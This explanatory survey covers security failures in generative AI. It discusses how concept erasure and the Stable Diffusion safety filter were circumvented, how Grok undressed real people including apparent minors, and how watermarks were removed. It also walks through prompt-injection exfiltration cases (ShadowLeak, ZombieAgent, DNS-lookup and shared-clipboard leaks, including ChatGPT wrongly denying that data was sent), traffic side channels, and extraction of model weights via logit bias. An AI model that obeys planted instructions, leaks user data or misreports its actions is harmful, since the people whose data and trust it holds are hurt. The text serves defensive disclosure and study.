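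Erased subjects can often be recovered. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues ran the same search on a model from which this method had erased nudity. The model produced nudity for about 20 per cent of the original prompts and 76 per cent of the altered ones. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* (2023), Pham and colleagues recovered subjects after each of the seven erasure methods they examined. They did this without changing the models' weights, searching only for a new input to represent the missing subject.

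A likely reason is that fine-tuning mainly breaks the link between a name and a subject. The model can still draw the subject from some other inputs, much as pruned models could still reproduce memorized photographs. Searching for these inputs requires access to the model's weights, or at least to a similar model, so erasure stops casual users more effectively than determined ones.

### Checking the finished picture

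An output filter checks the generated image, so a cleverly worded prompt alone does not defeat it. Stable Diffusion came with such a filter in 2022, but its developers did not document it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out how the filter functioned.

The filter compares v, CLIP's list of numbers for the finished picture, with 17 stored lists u₁ to u₁₇, each representing a forbidden concept, and blacks out the picture if for any of them

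v · uₖ / (‖v‖ ‖uₖ‖) > τₖ

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and τₖ is the threshold for that concept. Three more lists make the filter stricter when a picture resembles them.

The developers had published the filter's concepts only as lists of numbers, not as words. Rando and colleagues ran many candidate words through CLIP and looked for matches, much as an attacker guesses passwords. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three extra lists of numbers represented children. The filter did not check for violence or gore.

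The filter was also unreliable on sexual content. CLIP summarizes the whole picture, so an explicit detail in a busy scene might barely affect the result. Images of one type of scene got past the filter about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the team substituted Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman.

Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who acknowledged the filter's weaknesses and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit language. The team replied that this secrecy had kept people who built products on the model from learning that they needed a separate filter for violence.

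Later classifiers cover more categories but still perform poorly on some kinds of images. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test with about 10,000 real and generated images, found that classifiers developed for real photographs worked less well on generated ones. Hateful memes are especially difficult because some, such as a cartoon frog, are offensive only to people who know how extremists use them. According to Wu, the classifier built for *Unsafe Diffusion* was about 90 per cent accurate overall but only 44.19 per cent accurate on hateful memes.

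### Hosted services and downloadable weights

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can combine all these safeguards and show users only the pictures that pass. It can also update the safeguards when someone reports a weakness, and close the accounts of people who misuse the product.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without most of these safeguards. Qu and colleagues removed Stable Diffusion's filter before one experiment because it would have hidden the pictures they wanted to study. Only data filtering and concept erasure remain, since they affect the weights themselves, but further training can undo both.

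Further training can add subjects that the model never learned properly. Stable Diffusion could not draw any of 20 well-known memes from their names. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures of hateful memes, 24 per cent of its output combined a meme with a chosen person or group.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Weights and datasets are also hard to withdraw once people have copied them. This became a serious problem in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the collection of nearly six billion links and captions used to train Stable Diffusion.

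Possessing such images is a crime, even for research, so Thiel could not download the pictures to check them. Instead, he used the safety scores that LAION had published with the links to choose which ones to test. He sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine the material, checked results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hashes match only images that investigators have seen before.

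LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organizations. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the original. The same month, the company Runway took down its public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without giving a reason, but other people had already shared copies.

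A few thousand links to illegal images among billions may have had little direct effect on what the models can generate. Thiel warned that a model can also combine what it has learned from adult sexual content and from ordinary pictures of children, so removing the illegal images is not enough. Including those images in a public dataset also harms the children in them, regardless of what the model learned.

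### Undressing real people with Grok

A company that hosts an image generator can restrict its use, but this protects people only if the company does so. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared wearing bikinis or less. Users did not need a jailbreak. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a photograph and a few plain words were enough, including when the photograph was of a child.

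The practice spread quickly. The research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81 per cent showed people who presented as women, and 2 per cent showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, based on an assessment using Google's Gemini. By the end of the first week of January, users were making up to 6,000 bikini requests an hour, according to a *Guardian* analysis cited in The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

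Vergnolle puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of Grok's pictures. It is an estimate of images that appeared to sexualize children, which a court would not necessarily find illegal.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service". Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X then introduced measures to stop users from editing photographs into explicit images, which the British regulator Ofcom called a "welcome development" on 15 January, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok still produced such images when asked, despite these measures.

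Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In February, Ofcom decided that it had no jurisdiction in this case over xAI, Grok's developer, and announced its own tests of Grok on X. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. The investigation was still open then, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

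The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. That case was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other matters.

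An EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also applies to general-purpose systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company can therefore break the law without advertising an undressing tool.

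A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much unless regulators enforce the laws they already have. One day is too short to judge the ban, but by then the Grok investigations had gone on for most of a year without a final decision.

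### Recognizing generated pictures after release

When safeguards fail, platforms and viewers may still want to know whether a picture is real. A detector is a classifier trained on real and generated pictures to tell them apart. Zhang describes one called DE-FAKE, which compares a picture with its caption. If the picture has no caption, another model writes one. Generated pictures tend to match their captions more closely than real photographs do, because a photograph usually contains details that are missing from its caption.

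Detectors of fake images quickly become less accurate as new generators appear. In Wu's tests, one that examined only the picture recognized 98.4 per cent of fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version it had trained on, but just 36.7 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion XL. The rate for a detector that also used captions fell from 96.0 to 81.7 per cent. After further training on pictures from the newer versions, it recognized at least 96.6 per cent of fakes from every version. Developers therefore need examples from each new generator, and people who make fakes can use a generator that the detector was not trained on.

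A watermark avoids this problem because the generator adds a hidden signal that a matching program can find. Suppose that the signal is a message of 48 bits, and that the program reports a watermark if at least 41 of them are correct. In an unmarked picture each bit is right half the time by chance, so the probability of a false alarm is

P = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed over k = 41 to 48, ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

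C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. About three unmarked pictures in ten million would trigger the program, far fewer than with any ordinary detector.

The main weakness of watermarks is that they can be removed. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and used another model to clean them up. This removed 93 to 99 per cent of the watermarks made by one of the more robust methods. Some newer watermarks alter the structure of the picture and are harder to remove. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner reduced the best detection rate for these to 43 per cent without access to the detection program. People who run a downloaded model can usually skip the watermark.

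Another approach is to attach a provenance record, a digitally signed note stating how the picture was made, to the image file. The leading standard is C2PA, which both camera makers and AI companies use. The signature is very hard to forge, but someone can easily delete the note or take a screenshot, which does not copy it.

EU rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes. Marks help viewers only if platforms keep and show them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any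 sign that it was not real.

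## Private conversations and connected accounts exposed through chatbots

Chatbot users can be victims of attacks because many of them discuss their health, debts and legal problems with chatbots, and connect the chatbots to their mail and files. Researchers have shown how outsiders could reach this information through ordinary software flaws, patterns in encrypted traffic, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. Developers can usually fix a software flaw completely and make traffic much less revealing. Prompt injection is harder to stop because it exploits the way language models process text.

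### Software flaws and shared links

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by sending someone a link. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter Labs showed that opening such a link could expose the recipient's own private conversations.

ChatGPT can preview a web page from code in a conversation. Because a stranger may have written the code, ChatGPT runs it in a frame that the browser isolates from the main page. The researchers' conversation also contained an interactive graph, and to display it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library for mathematical notation, into the main page. Punto Informatico explains that MathLive's on-screen keyboard accepted messages from other frames without checking who had sent them. The preview could therefore pass code to the main page, where the browser ran it as if it were ChatGPT's own.

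The code then had the same access as the logged-in user. It could open conversations the user had never shared, send their contents to an outside server and act through the account. In the first version of the attack, the victim had to press the preview button, but in a later version opening the link was enough.

According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October through OpenAI's bug bounty programme and received $5,000. The web versions of ChatGPT blocked the attack from 26 October, two days before Parameter published the details. Parameter's researchers had tested the attack only on their own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used it against real users. MathLive's developers also changed the keyboard to accept messages only from its own site unless a developer allows others.

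This attack exploited a kind of flaw that can occur on any website that displays content from strangers, and the fix was standard. The attack involved no error by the language model.

Shared links have also exposed conversations without any flaw in the code. In 2025, ChatGPT offered an option that let search engines list a shared conversation, and many users chose it without realizing what it meant. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that they would have needed to understand, among other things, how search indexes work and why an unguessable link stops being secret once a search engine lists it. Infostart's *Eljárt a szája a ChatGPT-nek* (2025) reports that the publication Digital Digging examined 512 of these conversations and found people incriminating themselves and revealing trade secrets. OpenAI withdrew the option and began working with search engines to remove the conversations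 already listed.

When a chatbot's answer contains a stranger's details, it can be hard to tell whether the details are real, because language models also invent plausible people. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". Uzonyi had reported seeing another user's data in ChatGPT. OpenAI's bounty programme eventually accepted the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000.

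### What encrypted traffic reveals

A side channel reveals information through a by-product of a computation, such as how long it takes. Chatbots create one by sending each answer in small pieces as they generate it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record these sizes and the intervals between the pieces. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such a record reveals what a conversation is about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and intervals alone, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left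 out of the training data.

The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the classifier's average precision as it catches more of the real cases. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The best classifier scored at least 98 per cent for 13 of the 28 models, and 71.2 per cent for the most resistant model, Amazon's Nova Lite.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the attack would work if only 1 conversation in 10,000 was about the chosen topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the test was too small to support it firmly. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test, a single false alarm would correspond to 0.85 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. The precision at 20 per cent recall would then be

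0.2 / (0.2 + 0.85) ≈ 19 per cent

The researchers told the providers about the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of text to each piece to disguise its size. In a test on Microsoft's service, this lowered the score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, but McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical there. Their other results support this, since a service that scored 93.4 per cent in the main test had a projected precision of 2.3 per cent when the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations.

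Sending five or more tokens at once protected most models well, although GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable for unknown reasons. Mixing fake data into the traffic also helped, but doubled or tripled the amount of data sent. None of these measures removes the leak completely.

Shared servers create another side channel when they reuse earlier computations for prompts that begin the same way. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker sends guesses at the victim's prompt to the same server the victim uses. An unusually fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

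### Why models follow planted instructions

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or a shared document, so that the model follows them against its user's or developer's interest. Users can also exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions to extract a developer's system prompt, but theft of private data is usually more serious.

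When a chatbot reads an e-mail, the text enters the same token sequence as the user's request. Special markers show where each part begins, but these markers are tokens too, and the model's weights determine whether it follows a sentence in the e-mail as an instruction. Databases largely solved SQL injection by accepting commands separately from data, which they never execute, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for data.

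The wording of a request does not always show whether it is legitimate or an attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with a colleague's e-mail, and the e-mail asks for a copy of a contract. Sending the contract is part of the task, but the same request from a stranger could be an attempt to steal it. The right response depends on whether the sender is entitled to make the request. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026).

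An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if three conditions hold:

- The model has access to private data.
- The model reads content that the attacker can influence.
- The model can send information to a place where the attacker can see it.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, although planted instructions could still do other damage, such as deleting files. A connected mail account meets the first two conditions, because an inbox contains private messages and anyone can e-mail it. Developers have therefore often tried to control how data can leave.

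### ShadowLeak and OpenAI's ban on altering web addresses

In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering information and writing a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single e-mail could make the agent leak the contents of an inbox.

The attacker's e-mail looked like an ordinary message about a company reorganization but contained hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. The attack began when the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail. The agent read the attacker's message along with a genuine one that contained an employee's name and address. Following the hidden instructions, it added these details to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it, and the attacker's server recorded them. The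 user did not have to click on anything and saw no sign of the leak.

In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's device sent the data, for example by loading an image from the attacker's website. ChatGPT limited which addresses it could load such images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The agent's request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers and network could not see it.

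The attack failed at first because the agent recognized direct requests for personal data as malicious. Later versions worked only some of the time, but after the researchers had repeatedly reworked the e-mail, the attack succeeded in every test. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed the fix on 3 September. Radware published its report later that month.

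OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add a name or phone number to the end.

### How ZombieAgent got around the ban

Radware reported a way around this rule on 26 September 2025. Its *ZombieAgent* describes a new e-mail that contained a ready-made web address for each letter and digit and one for the space. Hidden instructions told ChatGPT to find a piece of private information and open the addresses that spelled it out. ChatGPT did not alter any of the addresses, but the attacker could reconstruct the information from the requests. Additional addresses recorded each character's position, in case the requests arrived out of order.

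The ban had removed the most convenient way to send data out, but any choice that an attacker can observe carries information. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, each visit conveys up to

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits

Ten visits are enough for a ten-digit phone number. Even a single fixed address can convey one bit, depending on whether ChatGPT opens it.

Radware also made the attack last beyond one conversation by using ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user for later. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation after it had used a connected account, and from opening an attacker's address stored in its memory. If the user uploaded a malicious file, however, instructions in the file could add a rule to ChatGPT's memory telling it to find a particular e-mail before every answer and follow the instructions in it. Neither restriction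 applied, because ChatGPT used its memory before the connected account and the attacker's addresses were in the e-mail.

The researchers showed that an attacker could also collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send the same e-mail to them. In another demonstration, they altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. Prompt injection can therefore cause harm even if no data leaves the system.

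OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, nearly twelve weeks after the first report. The rules about memory, like the ban on altering addresses, had blocked particular sequences of actions but not others that achieved the same result.

### Why OpenAI checks the whole address

Another possible defence is a list of trusted websites. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Tenable described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, including one in such a list. ChatGPT treated links to Microsoft's search engine Bing as safe, but Bing's advertising links redirect visitors to other websites, so attackers could use them to disguise a malicious address. OpenAI had fixed only some of the seven by then, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025).

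OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason not to rely on trusted websites. It describes a stricter check for ChatGPT, based on an index of public web addresses that a separate program compiles without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise it has to look for another website or warn the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

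An address made up to carry one user's data is very unlikely to be in the index, so the check would have stopped ShadowLeak's method. It would also stop ready-made addresses that exist only in an attacker's e-mail. In principle, an attacker could still convey information through the choice between public addresses, as in ZombieAgent. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, and uses it alongside other defences.

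### Leaks through ChatGPT's code environment

In 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed two attacks that didn't use web addresses. ChatGPT can write and run programs in an isolated environment, called a container, for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from these containers.

However, a program in the container could still look up a website's numerical address by name. These lookups travel through a chain of servers, the last of which belongs to whoever controls the name. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a malicious prompt could make ChatGPT put pieces of a conversation into the names it looked up. The attacker's server received the lookups and reassembled the text. The same channel could carry commands back into the container.

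The victim might copy a prompt containing the instructions from a website, perhaps because it promised better answers. The instructions could also be part of a GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share. In one demonstration, a GPT posing as a personal doctor sent the attacker a patient's name and its medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to another company, but it did not do so here because the system did not treat a lookup as sending data. When the researchers asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT wrongly said no. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February.

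The attack that Check Point disclosed in September moved stolen data from one ChatGPT account to another. Containers from different accounts could not communicate directly, but they all used the same internal service to install software. A container could attach notes to items in that service, and every other container could read those notes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the notes as "a shared clipboard".

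The attacker left a task on this clipboard from an ordinary ChatGPT account. A planted instruction then directed the victim's ChatGPT to look for the task on the clipboard and leave the result there. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while retrieving data from the victim's Gmail account for the attacker. The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice, according to ETN. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service involved.

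No check on web addresses could have detected either leak. The designers had considered direct connections to the internet and between containers, but both attacks used supporting services that the containers needed for normal work. To block every route out, a developer has to know about those that nobody intended for sending messages.

### Training, filters and user confirmation

Developers can also try to stop the model from following planted instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) distinguish defences that change the model from those that change its input and those that restrict the system around it.

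Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, covering documents as well as users' messages. In the training examples, the preferred answer follows the user's request and ignores commands in a document, though the model can still use the document's contents. This training makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions but does not rule it out.

Filters examine content before the model receives it. Some use a separate model to remove or rewrite anything that looks like an instruction. A simpler method, called spotlighting, marks or encodes outside text so the model can more easily tell that it came from outside. These methods also depend on what a model has learned, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that they generally offer no firm guarantee.

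An attacker can try again whenever a defence works, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of malicious e-mails, and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

An attacker can also test e-mails privately on the same product before sending one to a victim.

Asking the user for confirmation can stop an attack even when the model does not recognize it. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting requires approval before a connected app performs an action, so users can stop an unexpected message or transfer if the request clearly shows what will happen. But OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can teach people to click through them without thinking. Confirmation also works only for actions that the system classifies as needing it, as the attack through name lookups shows.

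Radware recommends continuously checking whether an agent's actions fit the user's original request. Such a check could flag an agent that was asked to summarize mail but tries to send an employee's address to an unknown website. It depends on correctly inferring what the user intended, so it may miss an action that an attacker has disguised as part of the task.

### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

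A design called CaMeL is based on the assumption that a model may follow planted instructions, and it limits what happens if the model does. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an assistant between two language models, one that plans the work and never receives untrusted content, and another that processes that content but cannot use tools.

Suppose a user writes, "Find the notes from today's meeting in my mail and send Anna a summary." The planning model turns the request into a short program, shown here in simplified form:

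```
notes = search_mail("today's meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize", notes)
send_mail(to="Anna", text=summary)
```

CaMeL then handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program using only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The notes cannot influence it because it has not seen them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
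3. The interpreter labels the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the design, explains that a label records where a value came from and who may read it.
4. The quarantined model writes the summary. If the notes contain a command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, this model has no tool for sending mail, and the program has no step that would do it.
5. The interpreter keeps track of the fact that the summary came from the notes. Before sending it, the interpreter checks the developer's security policy, which might require that Anna is allowed to read the notes.

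The labels matter most when untrusted content supplies a detail of the plan. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the notes to whoever was chairing the next meeting. The program would have to take the chair's address from an e-mail, and an attacker could send a false announcement with a different address. Separating the two models would not help, because the program's steps would be the same. But the label would show that the address came from an outsider's e-mail, and the policy could block the message because its recipient was not allowed to read the notes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL can stop.

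### Test results and attacks between agents

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use tools to complete tasks while reading content with planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran it with five different language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately. The team had switched off the security policies, which check where data might go, so this drop came from separating the plan from the data.

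The remaining weakness was more serious than the 0.2 per cent figure suggests. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2, the team asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on the messaging service Slack. One agent retrieved the applicants' details from a database, and another sent the message. In the database, an attacker had planted an instruction to e-mail the details to an outside address.

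The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, as CaMeL requires. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker. Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the data as untrusted was lost when the data passed between agents.

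The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model is given only the instructions. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

### What CaMeL cannot protect

CaMeL protects the plan but does not ensure that the content is true. A malicious e-mail can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and a user who relies on it may make a bad decision. Untrusted data can also influence which planned steps the program carries out. If the plan is to forward a message only when it is urgent, an attacker can make a message seem urgent so that the program forwards it.

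Some useful tasks, such as "Do whatever the client asks in this e-mail", require the assistant to read the content before deciding what to do. The planning model cannot anticipate every possible request, and if it reads the e-mail, it is no longer separated from the content.

CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted. If a victim pastes in a malicious prompt, as in Check Point's demonstrations, the attacker's instructions go directly to the planning model. The data-flow policy might still block the theft, but only if the people who write it know which tools can send data out. A policy that treated the code environment as sealed would have allowed the leak through name lookups.

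The guarantees also depend on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans use a restricted form of Python. Some of Python's features make it hard to check a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information will flow. For example, an error can change the order in which a program's steps run.

The controls that OpenAI introduced in 2026 are narrower than CaMeL. OpenAI's check on web addresses is a data-flow defence that covers only one route by which data can leave, and it works without a separate planning model. Users can remove one of the conditions for theft by disconnecting accounts that the assistant doesn't need, since it cannot leak mail from a mailbox it can't access, whatever instructions it follows.

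## Copying models and prompts through their outputs

Companies that sell access to a model want to keep its weights secret, because anyone with the weights could run the model for free and without its filters. They also want to protect the model's abilities, some of which a competitor can copy without the weights. Zhou and colleagues note that developers who build products on a model increasingly treat their system prompts as intellectual property, and some people sell prompts for image generators. Weights, abilities and prompts all shape a model's outputs, so the outputs contain information about them.

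### How scores reveal a chatbot's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the shape of a language model's last layer to recover some of the weights of OpenAI models that were available only through an API.

Before a model picks a token, its earlier layers reduce the text so far to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector v. The last layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the hidden vector into a list of scores z, one per token, which the software then converts into probabilities:

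z = W · v

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so its lists of 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with five words and a hidden vector of two numbers works the same way. The table gives its last layer and the scores for three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector in brackets.

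| Word | Weights in last layer | Prompt 1 (2, 1) | Prompt 2 (1, 3) | Prompt 3 (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | −2 |
| horse | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 7 |

Suppose an attacker knows only the scores. Every score for prompt 3 is three times the score for prompt 1 minus twice the score for prompt 2. For "cat", this gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. The scores for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the scores for prompts 1 and 2, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

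For a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than h prompts and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. For the three lists above, the strengths are about 10.8, 8.5 and 0. Two are not zero, so the hidden vector has size two. In practice, rounding errors keep the strengths from reaching exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop. Their estimate was within one of the true size for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

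The same calculation recovers the last layer, but only in the form

Ŵ = W · G

where G is an unknown table of h by h numbers. In the toy example, the attacker could use the scores for prompts 1 and 2 as the weights, so that "cat" gets 2, 1 and "dog" gets 1, 3. With a hidden vector of (3, −2), these weights give exactly the right scores for prompt 3. The scores alone cannot show which version the model really uses.

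### Reading the scores through OpenAI's API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, using a setting called logit bias, for example to discourage the model from using certain words.

Together, these two features exposed every score. A large enough bias B lifts any token i into the top five, where its log-probability yᵢ becomes visible next to that of a reference token R. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from all of them, so that amount cancels out when the attacker compares two tokens:

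zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query gave the scores of four tokens relative to the reference token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the size of the hidden vector, h, takes fewer queries, since the attacker needs scores for just over h tokens.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
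| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted any weights, and it confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The team deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team also informed every other service it knew to be vulnerable, including Google's PaLM-2, and some that were not vulnerable.

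OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper discusses several such changes. A provider can block queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities does not stop the attack, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and work out the scores from that. Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks in the paper, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes. A provider can also add meaningless dimensions to the last layer to make the model seem larger than it is.

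The attack recovered only the model's last layer and gave no information about the weights of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to those layers, because the calculations there are not linear. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or roughly 2 per cent. The team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although its width gives a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

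### Copying abilities by training on answers

A competitor can copy what a model can do without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, collects its answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can have a different design and size. Companies commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but Anthropic and its rivals forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

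A teacher model's reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic therefore gives customers only a summary of the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Copiers have tried to recover the full text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

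### The campaigns that developers described in 2026

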